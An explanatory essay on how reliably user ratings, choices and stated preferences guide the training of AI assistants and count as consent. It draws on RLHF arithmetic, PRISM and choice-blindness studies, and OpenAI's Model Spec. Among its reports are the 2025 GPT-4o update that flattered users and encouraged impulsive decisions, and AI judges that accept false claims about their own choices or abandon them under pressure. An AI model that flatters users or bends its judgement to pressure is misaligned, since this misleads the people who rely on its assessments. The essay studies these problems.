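# How reliable users' stated preferences are as a basis for training AI assistants and for consent

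## What users are asked, and how their answers are used

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude find out what people want by asking them and by recording what they pick. Any such procedure is called elicitation. Companies use some of the results as training signals, which change how an assistant answers everybody, and others as permissions, which allow the assistant to do something for, or to, one person. Both uses assume that people's answers are a fair guide to what they want.

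A hypothetical user, Ana, says in a survey that she wants brief, neutral answers. Over the following week she asks her assistant about a business plan, gets several long replies that praise her judgement, and gives each a thumbs-up. An assistant can't follow both her survey answer and her ratings, and neither shows which is the better guide.

Something similar happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern researchers call sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the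 primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Where the answers go

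Paired comparisons feed training most directly. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks which one they prefer, often on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Lambert reports that professional workforces, rather than ordinary users, produce the datasets for the most popular models, and puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. Users also make these comparisons when ChatGPT shows them two replies side by side.

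Ratings score one reply at a time, for example from 1 to 5. Developers usually train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data, though they can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated reply with a lower-rated one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the crudest form of rating and among the most common in live products. A company may train on these clicks, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or only use them to compare versions of a model. OpenAI's tests on small groups of users draw on thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Users usually cannot tell from the button how their click will be used. They may not even think of their choices as feedback. Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several pictures per request, and Lambert notes that the companies then train on the one the customer picks.

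Custom instructions are standing requests that a user types once, such as "answer briefly". They go to the model along with her messages, so they change her own replies at once but do not by themselves alter the underlying model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places custom instructions and memory among the product features that surround the model. Opt-in settings record a user's permission to switch on a feature or include her in a trial. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for people willing to try models early and comment on them.

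Surveys and interviews tend to affect the model less directly, through staff who read the results and change a product or policy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has surveyed Americans about AI and interviewed 81,000 Claude users with a tool it built for large-scale interviews.

Some AI companies consult the public on the written rules for their models. In an early experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to draft principles for a model from the preferences of people outside the company. OpenAI later consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate replies to each and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and people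 agreed with it about 80% of the time. Researchers and models used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some and declined or postponed others. Participants judged examples one at a time, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI inferred the rules from these judgments, and the participants never saw the final proposals.

### From comparisons to a reward

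The standard method for training on comparisons starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the next steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

1. Developers sample two or more replies to the same prompt, and people choose between them.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. It is often a copy of a language model with the last layer replaced. They adjust it until its numbers predict the recorded choices as well as possible.
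3. They train the assistant to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The link between numbers and choices in the second step is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of replies A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows. Turned round, the formula gives the lead that a set of choices implies:

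r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 70% of raters pick a warm reply over a plain one. The reward gap between the two replies is then ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If some of those raters picked the warm reply only because it flattered them, and 55% would have picked it otherwise, the gap should have been ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The 15-point distortion in the vote has made the reward gap about four times too large.

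The third step can magnify the error. Liu and colleagues write the strength of the penalty as τ. In theory, the assistant that best meets that objective multiplies the starting odds of the warm reply against the plain one by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ). If the two replies start out equally likely and τ is 1, the trained assistant gives the warm reply 70% of the time, matching its share of the vote. If τ is 0.25, it gives the warm reply 97% of the time, whereas the undistorted gap would have led to 69%. Both values of τ are illustrative, and real training only approximates this optimum.

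The gap of 0.85 reflects how many raters chose warmth, not how much any of them cared. Lambert notes that even when raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers reduce the answer to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. The gap would also be the same whether seven in ten raters always chose warmth and three never did, or every rater chose it 70% of the time. The choices determine only the differences between rewards. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the winner of a comparison may be a poor reply that was paired with a worse one.

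A choice also doesn't show the reason for it. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second reply, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these differences mattered to the rater.

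Random error is the lesser problem. If a fifth of the raters clicked without reading, a true 70% would appear as 66%, and the gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.66, but the same reply would still be ahead. Recruiting more raters would then make the estimate steadier, though it would still slightly understate the preference. More raters would not correct a bias that pushes most people in one direction, as flattery plausibly does. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. This question applies to Ana, who is judging praise of her own plan.

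### How much training still rests on human choices in 2026

Developers now use other sources of judgement as well as human feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and academic collaborators, write that human feedback still plays "a central role" in the later stages of training, alongside synthetic examples that developers generate from written specifications. Lambert describes the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

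Developers rely on written specifications for much of the rest of training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the values it intends for Claude, describes itself as crucial to the training process. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses, so training does not rely solely on human feedback. Developers need no opinions for some tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, but they have no such check for whether a reply to Ana is too warm.

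Human preferences also influence the substitutes for human ratings. The reasoning model that OpenAI used to apply its Spec had earlier been trained on data related to human preferences, and the company acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. Distortions in people's answers can therefore affect an AI judge's rating of a reply that no person has rated. Some rules also depend on users' preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style, on the ground that a user's feedback and context are the evidence of the style she prefers. This makes it more important to know how well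 feedback and context show what users prefer.

### What Ana wants, and in which sense

A stated preference is what a person says they want, whether in a survey, an instruction, a setting or written feedback. Ana's survey answer is one. A custom instruction against flattery would be another, but it would take effect immediately.

Her thumbs-ups are momentary approval, meaning ratings that a person gives during or just after an interaction. An analyst who concludes from them that Ana wants long, warm replies is inferring a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices or ratings of concrete options imply that they want. That inference can be wrong, since Ana may have valued the advice about pricing and put up with the praise.

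Her reflective preference is what she would endorse when informed, unhurried and aware of the consequences. Suppose she learns that the assistant praises nearly every plan it sees, and that she has put her savings into a weak one. She would probably side with her survey answer. But she might also decide that the encouragement helped her through a hard month, and that she had asked for brief, neutral answers only because she thought a serious person would. Her survey answer is therefore not necessarily more considered than her thumbs-up. A company that wants to know her reflective preference has to estimate it, and the usual data are a poor basis for doing so. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

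If the company now makes warm replies the default and Ana keeps her subscription, she has shown acceptance, meaning that she tolerates the feature or keeps using the product that contains it. She may not have noticed the change or found the setting that reverses it, or she may need the assistant for work. A company that counts continued use as success is measuring acceptance, which is not the same as wanting the feature or agreeing to it.

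Consent is permission that is informed, voluntary, specific and open to withdrawal. It is an act that changes what others may do to Ana, while the other terms describe her attitudes or evidence of them.

### Evidence for a reward, permission from a person

A training reward only requires a statistical signal across many people. If 70% of raters prefer warmth and the reward model reflects that, the model is fitted correctly even though the other 30% disagreed. People who dislike the result are worse off, but they can reduce the problem with a custom instruction. A developer can also discard careless answers, correct for known distortions and leave Ana out of the sample without wronging her.

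None of this applies to consent, which each user has to give for herself. Suppose the company wants to offer a mode in which the assistant remembers Ana's worries and begins conversations by encouraging her. If 95% of users like her have switched it on, the company has good reason to predict that Ana would agree, but she still hasn't agreed. If she does give valid consent, that is sufficient permission in her case, even if almost everyone else would refuse. Her consent is only weak evidence of what other users want, because people who opt in differ from people who don't.

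OpenAI makes a related distinction in its rules. In the version it described in March 2026, a model may adjust its tone and style to implicit cues, but changes to truthfulness and objectivity require explicit instructions. Infobae reports that the October revision keeps this distinction, so users can ask for a particular slant, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Ana's thumbs could therefore make her replies longer and warmer, but would not count as a request for a one-sided verdict on her plan. Under the October text, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should also help users reflect without treating its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says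 human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The distinction between what a user would prefer and what she has allowed matters most when an assistant acts on her behalf. One example in the October document, as described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, is a business trip to London that must be arranged within twenty-four hours on a budget of $4,000. The model must stay within those limits even where exceeding them would serve the user's interests, because correctly estimating what she would prefer does not give it her permission.

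Cases are harder when a user's instructions conflict. In another of the document's examples, a user asks the assistant to stop her ordering sweets on impulse and later requests a chocolate cake. According to Clubic, the assistant should ask once and place the order if she confirms the exception; if she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask at all. thezvi considers this rule defensible but would let people set restrictions that take considerable effort to lift. OpenAI follows the most recent explicit instruction, while thezvi thinks an earlier one should keep some force if the user gave it to restrain her later self.

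## Answers given without a settled preference

Ana's survey answer and her thumbs-ups conflict, and she may have no settled view of how warm her assistant should be. Choosing between the two assumes that she has one. She might have answered the survey differently if the company had asked on another day or in other words, and she might rate the same reply differently a week later.

In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that had little relation to their earlier ones. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this survey research to the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method described above. They argue that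 developers should find out whether a rating expresses any preference before deciding how to combine it with other ratings.

### Four kinds of answer

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Asking the same question again later exposes such answers. In the PRISM dataset, a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers discard non-attitudes or give them little weight, because they carry no information about anyone's values.

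A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, so it depends on the wording, order and context of the question. One PRISM rater scored the same reply 87 and later 54. The reply declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive, and the rater may have had a different quality in mind each time. Asking the same question in different words can test whether a preference is constructed.

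The format of a question can also change the answer. *Peering Through Preferences*, a paper from the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared ratings on a seven-point scale with direct choices between two replies. The two methods gave conflicting preferences 60% of the time, partly because people gave higher ratings to denser replies but favoured accuracy when choosing between two.

A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or a rater who has stopped reading. In one PRISM case, the model only repeated the user's message, and the same rater gave this failure scores of 47 and 1. Researchers can look for artefacts by reversing the order of the two replies and by checking for high scores on replies that plainly failed. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.

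A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what she chooses. It can still be half-formed. Ghafouri and colleagues classify one rater's preference this way. The rater gave scores of 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

The tests do not separate the first two kinds cleanly, because both produce unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues told them apart by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer one score to another. They classed all 18 unstable ratings of greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but that result follows largely from their rule. Some of these ratings may also have changed for a reason. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so a greeting might score differently after a good exchange than after a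 bad one.

Consistency tests can't detect when a rater misunderstands the question, a more basic weakness that Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If a company wants to know which replies are informative but asks which are "helpful", a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will give the same answers next week and pass every test.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to judge how alike two AI replies were. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet the raters agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each rater may have had a stable but different idea of what "similar" meant. To find out, researchers have to interview raters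 about how they understood the question, or compare how different groups respond to individual items.

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM were inconsistent. In an appendix covering 43,933 PRISM pairs, the figure is 55%, so it depends heavily on how the pairs are selected.

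Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI would be. A harm rating does not show what the rater wants from her own assistant. Of 673 pairs of ratings, 36% differed by 15 points or more. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because it covers only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request really was worse than the other. The three remaining pairs, which they considered equivalent, are a cleaner test, and about 17% of the ratings on those differed by more than 30 points.

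Two of the three pairs show when averaging helps. In one, both questions were about finding security flaws in an app. More than a fifth of raters gave the two questions scores over 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The other pair asked, in different technical language, how to override a reactor's safety systems. About a quarter of raters gave scores that far apart, including one who gave 100 and 0. The averages also differed, at 80 and 65, because the wording moved raters' scores in the same direction.

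### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters had smaller effects on the PluriHarms harm ratings than Ghafouri and colleagues report, according to details in their appendix. They report that it flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. They drew repeated panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as a verdict of "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. The 18.6% apparently comes from adding these together to get 28, but a developer would keep only the consistent half, which changed 17 verdicts, or 11%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

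Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, drawing 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven severity levels. A small change in who is on the panel will flip many more verdicts on these prompts than on a typical set of requests. The 11% figure therefore does not apply to ordinary requests, where even that rate would be high.

The more consistent raters were also stricter, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness. That conclusion depends on how they measured consistency. In this part of the study, they divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They did not compare repeated answers. By this measure, someone who rates every request about self-harm near 90 and every request about privacy near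 30 is more consistent than someone who separates mild from severe requests within each theme, though the second person may have thought harder about them. Filtering out less consistent raters could therefore remove considered, more permissive views along with the noise.

Other filters carry a similar risk because they flag people who disagree with everyone else. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the standard measures of agreement reward teams for removing raters who disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found in its tests that removing more people narrowed the range of opinion without identifying spammers any more accurately, because most spammers gave answers similar to those of careful raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead offers a statistical model that reduces individual error while keeping genuine disagreement between groups.

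Repeated questions are a fairer test, because a person with an unusual opinion can still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, at least 20 items apart, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Companies can't rely on screening people in advance instead, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Attention checks would not be enough either, because the contradictions persisted among people who passed them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting the data leads to a better reward model.

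### Reasons for choices never made

Another kind of experiment tests how firmly people hold a choice they have just made. Psychologists secretly replace the chosen item with the rejected one, then ask the person to explain the choice. They call failing to notice the swap "choice blindness". In the best-known version, people chose between photographs of faces and detected only 13% of the swaps.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations published in 2022. After half of the choices, participants saw one reply on a new page, labeled as the one they had chosen as better, and were asked why they chose it. Four times per person, it was actually the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the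 50 never objected.

One participant had picked a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the brightness of Venus. The page then displayed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that reply as specific and accurate.

Some people who missed a swap did not invent reasons in this way. Only 21% of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the reply the person had rejected. Another 34.5% drew on the reply the person had actually chosen, so some memory of the original preference had survived. A further 35.5% were too vague to attribute, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who never objected during the task later described the swaps in a questionnaire. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said outright that the reply was the wrong one, so some may have noticed a swap but suspected a fault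 in the website.

The sample was only 50 people, and 11 of them made all 18 detections, so the 200 swaps are not independent tests. The true detection rate could well be 5% or 15%, but it is very unlikely to be high. AI models sorted the explanations into categories, and Wu checked the results by hand.

Wu's result bears more directly on the use of people's explanations to check their choices than on the accuracy of training labels. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence of a settled view than it appears, including in OpenAI's public consultation on the Model Spec, where OpenAI asked participants to explain their rankings. The experiment does not show that 91% of training labels are wrong, because an ordinary rating platform stores the reply the person clicked without swapping it.

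Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models, none of them from the latest generation, that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, though some could do so only because their earlier reasoning was still visible to them. When that reasoning was removed, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu stated the models' choices correctly but pressed them to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time.

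### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Suppose 80% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and 20% of the labels then flip at random. Out of every 100 votes, 64 of the 80 for A stay the same and 4 of the 20 for B become votes for A, so measured support for A falls to 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap falls from ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Replacing a label with a random click lowers measured support half as much, on average, as flipping it, because a random click still matches the rater's preference half the time.

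In general, if a share p prefers A and a share f of labels flips, the observed share is

½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

With f at 20%, every majority's lead over an even split shrinks to 60% of its original size, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many raters (1/0.6²) to detect the same majority with the same confidence. The reward gap shrinks most for strong preferences, falling from 2.94 to 1.21 for a 95% majority and from 0.20 to 0.12 for a 55% majority. The reward model therefore understates how much more lopsided the 95% vote was than the 55% vote.

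Wu measured the effect by flipping labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the results. The average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. The arithmetic above puts the halving point for an 80% majority at 22%, between the two. The table shows that example alongside the loss of accuracy in Wu's smaller model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the reply people chose the higher score.

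| Labels flipped | Observed support for A | Implied reward gap | Fall in accuracy (Wu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy falls slowly because it depends only on which reply scores higher, and at 68%, A is still ahead. A team that monitors only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal. Wu also used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies and judged the picks with the undamaged model. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Those scores partly tracked length, so a model that had learned nothing about quality still tended to favour longer replies.

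Flipped preference labels do sometimes reduce accuracy. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the best benchmark score of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fell steadily as the share of randomly flipped labels rose to 10% and then 20%. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip depended on the pair of responses, accuracy fell sharply for all the established methods tested.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in two ways. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model then disagreed with its counterpart trained without flipped labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest gaps were flipped. The pattern held in both models, which may seem surprising because reversing a clear case is the bigger mistake. If it holds beyond this dataset, it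 is worrying, because people are also least sure of themselves on close calls.

HH-RLHF is a weak basis for general conclusions. Its replies are poor by current standards, and its labels were unreliable before Wu flipped any of them. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels with the scores of eight leading reward models. For over 25% of the pairs, at most three of the eight agreed with the human choice. Reward models can be wrong too, but the three people who re-examined a sample also reached only fair to moderate agreement with one another. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong, so the flips at the halving points of 16% and 33% were added to those existing errors. Some newer data look better. In a check of 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the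 time.

People still change their minds about replies from much newer models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance, but its direction is worrying given Wu's result.

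### When an unstable choice is still worth learning from

Someone who reverses a third of her choices may still have a preference. Suppose Ana would pick the shorter of two replies 80% of the time. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. That matches the rate in the three-day retest, so if nobody there switched to "about the same", the result is what one would expect from people with moderate preferences whose choices vary somewhat from day to day. Bradley–Terry models treat choices as probabilistic for this reason, and a reward model that learned Ana's 80% would have learned something true about her.

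Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts because she weighs brevity against detail a little differently each time, they consider it defensible to train on her choices as a weak preference. Data from many people can be stable even when individuals' choices vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare different ways of placing advertisements in AI replies. Across repeated random splits of the data, preferences estimated from each half matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97.

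Experiments with random errors also support the reply. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on a benchmark where guessing scores about 0.5. A model scored 0.80 when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary, and 0.76 when half were. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed about a third of 300,000 simulated labels. Larger reward models still improved along the predicted curve, though under the theory behind it, noisy labels mean more comparisons are needed.

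This rebuttal fails when answers vary with something the assistant should not learn. Suppose 55% of people prefer a short, accurate reply, but a fifth of them click on the longer one because it looks more thorough. The short reply then gets 44% of the vote and loses. As with flattery, more raters would not correct this, and a split-half test would not reveal it, since both halves would contain the same error. Methods that correct for noise may not help either. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a test in which researchers flipped labels according to reply length. When they flipped 20% or more, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than the standard method.

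Answers from people with no opinion do less harm if they are random, because they only add noise to the data. But these people still have to choose a response, and they may well go by length, position or a confident tone. If many of them rely on the same cue, the reward model will learn a preference that none of them has.

A real but weak preference is less useful when a company asks about it only once. If Ana chooses short replies 80% of the time, thousands of comparisons will show her preference clearly. But if she is just as inconsistent when she fills in a settings page, there is a one in five chance that she will choose long replies, and the assistant will follow that choice until she changes it.

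## Stated priorities compared with ratings and choices

People with a settled preference may still describe it inaccurately, or may describe it accurately but then favor responses that don't match it. To check for either problem, researchers need stated preferences and choices from the same people. The PRISM dataset, used in several examples above, has both.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. Most then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every reply on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers. Afterwards the participant rated how well the highest-scoring reply had done on the same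 qualities, and how much each quality had mattered to the choice.

The survey priorities correlated only weakly with these later reasons. One difficulty is that nearly everyone values factuality, good writing and helpfulness in the abstract. All three averaged between 86 and 90 out of 100, so these answers barely distinguish one person from another. Opinions differed much more on whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, a priority that averaged 54. Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual" rather than "revealed" preferences, because economists use "revealed" for preferences inferred from choices under particular assumptions.

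### What the ratings rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset to test whether people who give a quality higher priority also favour replies that have more of it. Their working paper covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 replies to opening prompts. For each of seven qualities in the PRISM survey, the researchers chose a text feature that a program could measure. Numbers and capitalised words stood for informativeness, phrases such as "on the other hand" for a range of viewpoints, cautionary phrases for safety, and closeness in meaning to the prompt for helpfulness. They also measured five features that the survey did not ask about, including length, formatting and refusal language.

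Length had the strongest link with ratings. Among replies to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. The corresponding figure for closeness to the prompt, the strongest of the seven stand-ins, was 3.7 points. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" with ratings 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases had almost no link with ratings. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven stand-ins did.

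That describes the average rater. To see whether individual priorities mattered, Chen and colleagues let the weight that a person gives a feature depend on her survey answer:

weight = b + g × S

Here b is the average weight, S is how far the person placed the matching quality above or below her own average priority, in standard deviations, and g is the extra weight that goes with one more standard deviation of priority. If stated priorities predict ratings, g should be positive. Across the seven qualities, g averaged 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. By this measure, a person's stated priorities barely predict what she will reward in her ratings.

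### Why the result depends on the measure

Because the stand-ins may have been flawed, Chen and colleagues tried a different measure, based on how other participants had judged the model that wrote each reply. A model scored high on safety if many people found its replies safe, whatever phrases it used. With this measure, g averaged 0.93. People who gave a quality relatively high priority did tend to favour models that others saw as strong on it.

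General quality does not fully explain this link. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with other people's judgements of a different quality, the average fell to −0.06. In a statistical model that included all the measures, the link was strong for helpfulness and good writing but almost absent for "reflects my values", perhaps because one person's judgement of whether an AI model shares their values is weak evidence of whether it shares someone else's.

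The text features failed partly because they had little to do with what readers perceived. Readers did not find replies with many numbers and names noticeably more factual, but they did find longer replies more factual. A person who says she values facts and then rewards long replies may therefore be consistent, because those replies seem more factual to her. Chen and colleagues did not independently check the facts, so they could not tell whether the longer replies were more accurate.

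The 0.93 warrants caution. Averaging judgements of a model over many raters removes noise that remains in any measure of a single reply, so some of the improvement over the text features may come from averaging rather than from a better match with what people meant. The judgements also describe only the replies people had chosen, and models that did well on one quality usually did well on the rest.

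### Asking for something concrete

Participants did mention length when they could write freely. After each conversation, they commented on what an ideal exchange would have looked like. Chen and colleagues searched these comments and detected at least one request for shorter replies from 7% of participants and at least one for longer or more detailed replies from 24%.

People who more often asked for shorter rather than longer replies in their other conversations gave length less weight. The fitted line implies that someone who asked for shorter replies every time would give length a weight about 6.2 points lower than someone who never mentioned length. Since the average weight was 5.6, such a person would have no preference for longer replies. Few people asked that consistently, so this is an extrapolation. The link also held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations.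 The survey priorities, taken relative to one another, did not predict the weight on length.

The search rules identified only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder would have found. Chen and colleagues also added this analysis after writing their plan. Requests showed no clear link with the ratings in the conversations they described. This may be because people ask for shorter replies when all four are too long, in which case the request applies to all of them and doesn't distinguish between them.

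Even so, the result suggests that a company could use the "brief" part of Ana's survey answer, because a developer can measure and change the length of a reply directly. Whether a reply seems neutral depends much more on how she reads it.

### How much personal information adds

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two replies a person would rate higher in a conversation left out of the training data. A pooled model, which learns one set of weights for everybody, was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the slider priorities did not detectably improve the predictions, and adding demographic details and experience with AI made them worse. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible pooled model without personal information gained 1.11 points.

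People differ in how much they value longer replies. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and individual weights had a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies, but it is hard to identify who they are. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, from random halves of their conversations, the two estimates hardly correlated. In their simulations, six conversations per person gave this result even when the differences between people were real and stable.

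*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested personalised models on the people they were meant for. In 2025, 530 of the original participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model. The second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third also learned a separate representation of each user from that user's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the user in its instructions.

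| Model | Share of opening choices | Rating after the conversation, relative to the generic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on ratings, adapted to the user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people. Adapting the model to the individual added about 1.5 points out of 100.

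The poor result for written descriptions is weaker evidence against stated preferences than it looks. For half the participants, the description contained only demographic details, and models using these descriptions averaged 52. For the other half, it also drew on the person's stated wishes, conversations and ratings, and the average was 59, about the same as the generic model. Models with a description also wrote the shortest replies. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, these models' disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The models were small, and the researchers expect written descriptions to work better in the leading systems.

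Participants' statements seemed durable. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. When given the chance to edit the text, 47% did, though mostly in small ways. Agreeing with an earlier statement is an easier test than writing it again, because people often accept a view presented to them as their own, as the choice-blindness experiments found.

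### Instructions against past choices

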